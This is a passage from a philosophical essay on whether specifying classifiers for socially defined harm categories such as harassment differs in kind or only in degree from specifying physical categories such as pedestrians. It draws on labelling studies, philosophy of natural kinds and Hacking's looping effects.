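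Developers can make a language model more lenient by changing its instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewriting a strict policy as a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe. This control is imperfect, because moving the exceptions to another place in the policy also changed some verdicts. Liao and colleagues reduced the inconsistency in their own test by adding explicit priorities and exemptions to the rules, which suggests that the models had been applying unwritten ones.

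### The question matters more than the object

Three of the four codes concern photographs of physical things. A dog's size, like a pedestrian's height, is not a product of social norms, yet people answered differently when a rule depended on it. This gap in answers therefore cannot come from the kind of object in the photograph, and the largest gaps were not in the setting with speech.

Street scenes could presumably produce the same gap. Labellers might readily say that a woman is crossing outside a crosswalk but hesitate to say that she is breaking the law, even where that is illegal. Pedestrian labels avoid this problem because calling someone a pedestrian doesn't accuse them of anything.

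Whether labels are factual or normative affects where developers can weigh one kind of mistake against another. Borg and colleagues weighed missed pedestrians against needless braking when they set the requirements for SMIRK, their emergency-braking system. The labels recorded only where the pedestrians were, so the team could have changed that balance without relabelling the data. A normative label may already reflect a similar balance that the labeller chose but nobody recorded. If a platform then raises its own threshold to protect users from wrongful removal, it may be allowing for the same risk twice.

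### Whether the lenient labels are mistakes

A defender of the formula can reply that the formula was right and the labellers were wrong. Under the pet code, large dogs are unsuitable, so a large dog violates the code and a labeller who passes it has made a mistake, even if she meant well.

People sometimes deny that a rule was broken even when they know the relevant facts. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw told participants about drivers, chess players and others who break a rule through no fault of their own. In one story, Doreen drives at 60 miles per hour where the limit is 55 because her speedometer is faulty. Among participants who correctly stated both her speed and the limit, only 45% agreed that driving at that speed was incorrect in any sense. Across all five stories, the figure was about half. When a chess player in another version had no such excuse, nearly everyone said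 that he had broken the rules. Participants also answered more accurately when they could say that someone had broken a rule "unintentionally", which suggests that many had denied the violation to avoid blaming anyone.

These participants contradicted facts they had just accepted, but the labellers in the normative condition mostly did not. Those labellers were less likely to say that the dog broke the code, but also less likely to say that it was large, so their verdicts could follow from their own view of the facts. They seem to have used a higher threshold for calling a dog large. The photographs also showed no excuse for breaking the rule, such as a faulty speedometer.

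Professional judges depart from written law too. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a hypothetical car-accident case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The task was to decide which state's law applied, and the experimenters had designed each version of the case to have one legally correct answer. GPT-5 gave that answer every time, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. If a judge's only job is to apply written law to stated facts, GPT-5 is clearly the better judge.

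Posner and Saran are more cautious. Some of the judges had to decide which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and that test leaves room for discretion. Legal realists would add that judges sometimes depart from the letter of the law to reach a just result, and that this helps the law develop. The experiment gives that view limited support, because the judges did not favour the more sympathetic party and their rulings looked rather random. In an earlier experiment described in *Judge AI* (2026), judges did favour sympathetic defendants, although sympathy was legally irrelevant. The two sides disagree about whether that was justice or bias.

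Balagopalan and colleagues think that a system meant to reproduce human judgment should learn from normative labels, preferably ones collected under conditions designed to limit bias. They point out that courts don't usually ask juries to report their findings of fact before giving a verdict. This supports using normative labels to record how people judge, but a landlord may want the written code applied as it stands, even when most people would let a dog stay.

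Which labels are mistaken depends on what "large" means in the code. If it means what people ordinarily call a large dog, the lenient labellers required too much before finding a violation. If it means too large for an apartment, the factual labellers answered a different question, and the formula used their answers to find violations where the code has none. The landlord can settle this by replacing "large" with "over 25 kilograms" and weighing the dogs. Obscenity can't be measured this way, so a forum's staff have to decide how sure a labeller should be before she calls a comment a violation, and put that in the specification.

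## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

Specifying a classifier for a physical category, such as pedestrians, differs in kind from specifying one for a socially defined category, such as obscene comments, only if one specification needs a step that the other does not, and more data, better labellers or finer wording could not replace that step. For example, a forum's staff may have to decide how sure a labeller must be before she calls a comment obscene, and they cannot settle this by examining the comments further. If specifying a pedestrian classifier requires the same sort of choice, then that choice does not set harm categories apart.

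Philosophers have debated a similar question about species, mental disorders and groups of people. They were not discussing classifiers, so most arguments about classifiers are reconstructions that combine their views with those of safety engineers.

### Rival norms and rival purposes

One argument for a difference in kind comes from the example of the teammates who trade insults that their school would punish. No author states the argument in this form, so what follows is a reconstruction.

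1. A specification of harassment has to say whose norm determines what is abusive.
2. Observation can show what the team's norm is and what the school's norm is, but not which of them should count.
3. So someone has to decide which should count.
4. A specification of pedestrians needs no such decision.
5. So harassment needs a step that pedestrians do not.

The fourth premise is the weak one. Someone who thinks the difference is only one of degree can point out that organisations define "wheelchair user" differently because they need the class for different purposes. If the boundaries of both classes depend on purpose, then setting either boundary requires a decision that can't be made by observation alone.

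Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, defends a general version of this view, on which human aims, including ethical and political as well as scientific ones, determine which kinds are worth recognising and where their best boundaries lie. This applies even to species of fish, though the fish themselves don't depend on anyone's norms. The Alabama sturgeon is listed as critically endangered because biologists recognised it as a separate species rather than one population of a more widespread fish. The wish to conserve it favoured the narrower boundary. But if biologists split every species this finely, there would be more small, vulnerable groups than anyone could protect, so another conservation aim favours wider boundaries.

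Brigandt's psychiatric examples are closer to harassment. Widening the definition of a disorder gives more people a right to treatment but exposes more people to the stigma of a diagnosis. Brigandt discusses oppositional defiant disorder, which American psychiatrists often diagnose in boys who act out at school. The philosopher Nancy Potter argues that defiance can be a rational response to racism for some Black boys, and that teachers and psychiatrists judge it by the standards of the dominant group. Her main complaint is about how psychiatrists wrote the category, not about a few mistaken diagnoses. Similarly, if a platform wrote its harassment rule around one group's manners, its labellers could apply the rule perfectly and still treat other groups unfairly.

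Khalidi disagrees about the role of aims, warning in a passage Brigandt quotes that interests other than the pursuit of knowledge may "sidetrack investigators from uncovering real causal patterns". Brigandt replies that some such interests are legitimate and others are not, and that anyone who wants to improve people's health has to find real causes anyway. But even if Khalidi's view were right, it would not support the fourth premise, because avoiding collisions is also a practical aim, and the warning would therefore apply to a carmaker's pedestrian class as much as to a platform's harassment class.

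The fourth premise is therefore false as it stands, but a narrower version still holds. Braking tests can show whether grouping wheelchair users with riders serves a carmaker's purpose. A platform might aim to protect users from abuse, but that purpose already contains the disputed norm. The team and the school both oppose abuse but disagree about what it is. Nobody can test which boundary prevents the most abuse until someone has chosen a standard for counting it.

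The platform could state a purpose that doesn't mention a norm, such as reducing the number of messages people dread. Researchers could ask recipients which messages they dreaded and test rules against the answers. But people also dread a message that ends a relationship, or one from a friend who wants his money back. Those messages would belong to the new class, although few people would call them harassment. The norm separates messages that are merely unwelcome from messages the sender should not have sent. Dropping the norm makes the boundary easier to test but also changes the class, much as baseball partly changed what a strike was in order to measure it.

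### What everyone could be wrong about

Another argument for a difference in kind is that people can be wrong about physical facts but not about the conditions they themselves stipulate for a category. Everyone on a foggy street, for example, could be wrong about whether a person is in the road. If harassment is a category defined by stipulation, a specification of it can't be false in the way a specification of pedestrians can.

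The argument about classifiers is again a reconstruction, but some philosophers hold its premise about stipulation. Thomasson defends a version of it for institutional kinds, and Ereshefsky accepts it where a government sets the conditions for membership by law, as it does for permanent residents.

Ereshefsky contrasts this with the category *Black American* as sociologists use it. The category depends on what people think, including racist beliefs about its members. But sociologists also claim that those beliefs affect where Black Americans go to school, how much they earn and how long they live, and evidence could prove any of these claims wrong. A claim is beyond the reach of evidence because somebody stipulated it, and dependence on minds is not enough to put it there.

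The argument about error rests on an uneven comparison between an instance of one class and the conditions for the other. The two classes look alike when instances are compared with instances and conditions with conditions. Everyone could be wrong about whether a figure in the fog has a foot on the ground, or about whether the teenager asked the sender to stop. But nobody could discover that it is false to count people with one foot on the ground as pedestrians, or to count ten messages as "repeated", because these are rules, which can be bad but not false.

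Both classes also mix stipulation with claims that could be wrong. Ereshefsky's example is the Canadian hundred-dollar bill. The Bank of Canada decides which pieces of plastic are hundred-dollar bills, so nobody could show by experiment that it had picked the wrong ones. But people could be wrong that the government accepts the bills for tax payments. In the same way, a platform decides that the tenth message breaks its rule, but it could be wrong that people who receive ten such messages are more likely to close their accounts. A carmaker decides that a cyclist with a foot on the ground is a pedestrian, but it could be wrong that such people stay slow for the next second.

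The argument is more persuasive when norms change. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, distinguishes two ways something can depend on ideas. A woman who decides she is too fat and loses weight has really changed. By today's standards, the first Miss World looks rather plump and short in old photographs, but nothing in the photographs has changed. Cooper thinks this second sort of change is a sign that a kind, such as *attractive women*, is merely subjective.

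A person walking across a road in an image from 2015 is still a person walking across a road. But whether someone in the image counts as a *pedestrian* can change, as it does for wheelchair users when ASAM moves them to another category. The label of a message can change in the same way if its readers took it as banter in 2015 but would now call it abusive. In both cases, a developer can keep the old label correct by adding a date or version. The difficulty is noticing the change, especially when a school's norms shift, because nobody announces that the way ASAM announces a new version.

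### Applying a rule

Comparing physical and socially defined categories on equal terms also supports an argument that they differ in degree. Once a specification sets the conditions for a class, whether an item meets them doesn't depend on the labellers' verdict. This is true of both pedestrians and harassment, so labellers do the same sort of work on each and can be wrong about either.

Socially defined and physical categories both leave some cases open. A rule about harassment may not settle how to label a new type of faked video, and if no community has a norm about such videos, one could argue that a labeller has nothing to be right or wrong about. A labelling guide for street scenes also leaves a case open when someone rides a new sort of scooter that the guide doesn't mention. Labellers also judge facts differently when a rule depends on them, but Balagopalan and colleagues found this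 effect for the size of dogs, which is a physical property.

A better reply is that some rules, possibly including a rule against "degrading" messages, use the labeller's own reaction as the standard, while no rule for identifying pedestrians does. The argument therefore holds only for rules that use some other standard, though developers can usually write such rules.

Another argument for a difference of degree is that if the same method can specify both pedestrians and hate speech, the two problems are of the same kind. Salay and Czarnecki think that specifying pedestrians requires partial rules plus examples. The ten-question checklist for hate speech needed the same combination, because Girón and colleagues had to use labelled examples to turn the ten answers into one verdict.

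That conclusion doesn't follow, because one method can work for different problems. The strike zone is also evidence against a close connection between examples and norms. Although people invented the class, a computer can apply the automated version without any labelled pitches.

Someone who believes in a difference in kind could add that physical and socially defined categories need examples from different people. Almost anyone can label a crouching child as a pedestrian, but only someone who knows the team can supply an example of what the teammates would find abusive. This difference is real, but it follows from the need to choose whose norm counts. There is no reason to look for labellers who know the team until someone has chosen the team's norm.

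### A wider class to fall back on

A carmaker can escape some of these difficulties by making the car avoid every obstacle. If platforms have no equivalent option, they face a problem that carmakers can escape. This argument, also a reconstruction, has three premises.

1. A carmaker can do without a definition of "pedestrian" by using a wider class, obstacles, that includes every pedestrian in the car's way.
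2. A platform could do without a definition of "harassment" only by blocking a wider class that includes all harassment and that it can define without a norm.
3. Harassment can consist entirely of ordinary words, so any such class would include a great deal of ordinary speech.

It follows that a platform has to define harassment, while a carmaker doesn't always have to define pedestrians.

Of the 7,528 Instagram messages that the adolescents received, 41 ended up labeled "harassment". A filter that blocked everything would stop all 41, along with 7,487 harmless messages, or about 183 for each harassing one. A filter that blocked only insults and threats would stop far fewer messages, but it would let through all thirty messages to the teenager.

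Suppose a classifier would miss 10 of the 41. Ignoring the classifier's own false alarms, blocking everything does less harm only if

10 × (harm of a missed message) > 7,487 × (harm of blocking a harmless one)

so a missed message would have to be about 750 times as bad as a blocked one. Some people might accept that ratio for death threats, but hardly anyone would accept it for all harassment.

Requiring a car to avoid all obstacles, rather than only pedestrians, has fewer drawbacks because the car should avoid most of the other obstacles, such as bollards, anyway. By contrast, there is no such reason for a messaging platform to block ordinary messages, since people use it to send them.

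The best reply is that the wider class can be defined by sender instead of by words. A platform can let the teenager block an account, so that none of its messages reach her. A server can apply this rule exactly, without labellers or a definition of abuse. The rule also stops harmless messages from the same person, but she has chosen to do without them. Blocking is probably the closest a platform can come to detecting every obstacle.

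Blocking does not fully protect the recipient, because the sender can open another account, or thirty classmates can send one message each. The teenager may also be afraid of what the sender will do when he finds out that she has blocked him. Blocking protects only the person who does it, so it does little about hate speech addressed to a sympathetic audience. The obstacle requirement is also incomplete, because a car still has to predict which obstacles will move into its path.

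Whether a wider class is available as a fallback also has little to do with norms. A tumour is a physical thing, but a surgeon who can't find its edge can't remove the whole organ if the patient needs it to live. A child seat counts as recalled only because someone decided to recall it, but a marketplace that couldn't recognise recalled seats could ban all second-hand ones without losing much. The lack of an acceptable fallback may be the biggest practical difference between moderating messages and detecting pedestrians, but whether a fallback is acceptable depends on what else the wider class contains.

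### People who respond to being classified

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave a different reason for treating some classes as special. Classifying people can change them, whereas a quark doesn't change when physicists classify it. In his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, Hacking called the people whom researchers classify "moving targets" and this process the "looping effect".

In *Capricious Kinds*, Laimann (2020) divides the loop into two phases. People first change because of how others classify them, and those in charge of the classification then revise it because it no longer fits. In Hacking's account, schizophrenia went through the loop twice. Doctors at first regarded hearing voices as a minor symptom of many conditions, so patients reported it freely. About thirty years later, doctors found it in so many patients that they made it a main criterion for the diagnosis.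 When schizophrenia became a diagnosis people wanted to avoid, patients stopped reporting voices and doctors gave the symptom less weight.

Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, sets out Hacking's argument roughly as follows.

1. People are aware of how others classify them and change in response.
2. Classifications in the human sciences therefore change the people they classify.
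3. Researchers have to revise the classifications to keep up with these changes.
4. So the things that the human sciences classify are inherently unstable.

Tsou accepts the first two premises but denies that they establish the third. An HIV diagnosis changes people's lives and may make them feel stressed or stigmatised, but doctors don't have to redefine HIV as a result. A loop occurs only if many people change in the same way and the change is large enough to make the old definition wrong. Tsou thinks this happened with hysteria and multiple personality. Depression is an intermediate case. Sadness and lack of energy are part of it everywhere, but people in Western countries more typically express it as guilt, and people in China as headaches and dizziness.

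Other critics reply that loops also occur when the things classified are not people. In *Interactive Kinds*, Khalidi (2010) gives the example of dogs. Humans picked out the tamer wolves and bred from them, and the descendants changed so much that people needed new categories, eventually including breeds such as the golden retriever. Tsou adds the example of marijuana. After governments classed it as an illegal drug, growers moved it to hidden sites and developed much stronger strains, and botanists now disagree about whether the plant is one species or several.

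Hacking answered such examples by pointing out that a microbe doesn't know how anyone has classified it, and that when doctors protect people against tuberculosis, "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Khalidi responds that a label for people also does nothing until somebody acts on it, for example by treating a patient differently. Cooper adds that a mechanism that affects only one kind of thing need not make that kind fundamentally different. Only bacteria are vulnerable to antibiotics, and nobody concludes that bacteria are not a natural kind. If kinds of people do change faster than other kinds, they may simply be less useful for making predictions.

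Laimann agrees with the critics that instability doesn't set these kinds apart, but thinks Hacking was right to see a problem. A kind is hard to study when researchers don't know why its members change or stay the same. Fast change doesn't prevent understanding. In some strains, a single bacterium can grow within thirty hours into a population in which every letter of the genome has mutated thirty times, and biologists still understand bacteria well.

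Laimann argues that feedback which keeps people as they are can be worse than feedback which changes them. A society that expects men and women to differ in character may bring them up differently, which makes them differ. Researchers then take the difference as evidence that the expectation was right. When people stop fitting a classification, researchers can at least see that something is wrong with it.

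Laimann argues that many kinds of people are hybrids. The kind *unemployed* combines a base (having no paid work while being available for it) with a social status that includes stigma. Researchers who study only the base can miss causes that work through the status. For example, research on the health of unemployed people concentrated on lack of money and of daily structure and paid little attention to stigma. Laimann recommends caution about such kinds but does not think they require a radically new method. This position falls between Hacking's view and that of the critics.

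None of these philosophers discusses moderation, where the sender of a message can respond to a label even though the message can't. Suppose a platform forbids ten or more messages after a request to stop, and people who want to frighten someone start sending nine. The senders have changed, as in Tsou's second premise, but whether the platform has to revise its specification depends on how it wrote the rule. Because this rule sets a number, the platform has to change it to cover the new behavior. If the rule had instead forbidden any further messages after a request to stop, nine messages would already break it, just as a patient who changes his habits after a diagnosis still has HIV. The developers might still have to retrain the classifier, but they could keep the same definition.

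People also respond to the category of pedestrian. In Laimann's terms, a pedestrian's base is being a person on foot, and the status includes the right of way at a crosswalk. Many people walk to the crosswalk because of that status. According to one NTSB account, Uber's software did not allow for people who crossed elsewhere.

The greater difference is whether people want to be detected. Someone crossing a road usually wants the car to detect her, while someone who harasses others has a reason to avoid detection. This makes harassment harder to detect, but it does not make it a different kind of problem, because smugglers also have a reason to hide physical goods from a scanner.

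### Comparing the two cases at each step

The arguments that physical and socially defined categories differ in kind fail when applied to each group as a whole, except for the argument about choosing whose norm counts. This suggests a third position, that the difference lies in particular steps of specification and particular features of a category, and so does not follow the division between perception tasks, such as detecting pedestrians, and moderation tasks.

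This position is also a reconstruction. The closest published view seems to be in the philosophy of social groups. In *Real Kinds in Real Time*, Bach separates five questions about kinds of people, such as the operators of military drones: which kinds exist now, how existing kinds should change, which new kinds people should create, how to represent kinds politically, and what to call them.

Bach thinks that values give us "very minimal" freedom in deciding what exists now. For example, drone operators have high rates of stress and burnout because of their training and working conditions, whatever a theorist would like to be true. Anyone who wants to change a group's situation has to begin with an accurate description of it. Values give us moderate freedom in deciding how kinds should change and which ones to create, and somewhat more in deciding how to represent and name them. Bach argues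 that some philosophers exaggerate this freedom because they treat these questions as one.

A platform likewise has some freedom to decide which messages to forbid, but it cannot decide which ones frighten its users. The table applies the same approach to specification, comparing a person pushing a bicycle with a series of unwanted messages.

| Step | Bicycle: what settles it | Bicycle: who can be wrong | Messages: what settles it | Messages: who can be wrong |
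| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Choose the concept | The carmaker's aim, such as predicting people's paths | The carmaker, if the concept doesn't serve the aim | The platform's aim, such as protecting users from abuse | The platform, if the concept doesn't serve the aim; perhaps also about what counts as abuse |
| 2. Draw the boundary | A rule about people with bicycles, which braking tests can check | Whoever wrote the rule, if the car predicts badly | A rule about repetition, and a choice of whose norm counts | Whoever wrote the rule, about what the norm is; no test can check the choice of norm |
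| 3. Label examples | Where the person's feet and the bicycle are | Every labeller | The timestamps, the recipient's wishes and the chosen norm | Every labeller, unless their own reaction is the standard |
| 4. Test the classifier | New recordings, checked against other sensors or later frames | The labellers and the testers | New conversations, checked with recipients and members of the community | The labellers and the testers; a recipient may also misremember |
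| 5. Correct mistakes found in use | Crashes, near misses and needless braking | The engineers, about the cause | Complaints, appeals and signs that the norm has changed | The platform, about the cause or about the norm |

Most rows show a harder version of the same problem. Labellers can check where a person's feet are by looking at the next frame, but they may have to ask a recipient what she wanted, and she may not want to answer. A car's mistakes can leave dents and sensor records, but people may never report a harassing message. These differences matter a great deal in practice, but better evidence would reduce them.

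More data, better labellers and finer wording could not settle whose norm counts in a socially defined category. Classifying bicycles requires no such choice, because even a disputed rule about them refers only to physical features, and road tests can compare the alternatives. This part of drawing the boundary therefore meets the test for a difference in kind.

Roads, like messages, involve socially defined categories. If a self-driving car must classify whether a person with a bicycle has the right of way, its specification needs a norm, and cameras can't show which country's norm should apply. The developer hardly notices this choice because people accept that the law depends on where the car is driving. The same is true of a stop line. But when two people in different countries exchange messages, or teammates write to each other outside school hours, there may be no accepted authority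 to decide which norm applies.

Some parts of a harassment rule, such as the number of messages and the recipient's wishes, don't require a choice of norm. A ban on recalled car seats depends on a norm, but nobody has to choose between competing norms because sellers accept the marketplace's authority.

A harm category differs in kind from a category like "pedestrian" in one respect, because it is by definition a class that a norm forbids. This doesn't make the rest of its specification different in kind. A developer who thinks that harassment is a different kind of problem throughout may attribute every disagreement between labellers to their values, and so miss cases where two labellers disagree because one of them didn't see the request to stop.

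The opposite mistake is to label harassment exactly as one labels pedestrians, letting the majority of labellers determine every label. A majority vote is a reasonable way to correct slips in counting messages. But when labellers disagree about whether the team's standard or the school's applies, the result depends on which group has more labellers on the project that week, and the records show only a ground truth label.
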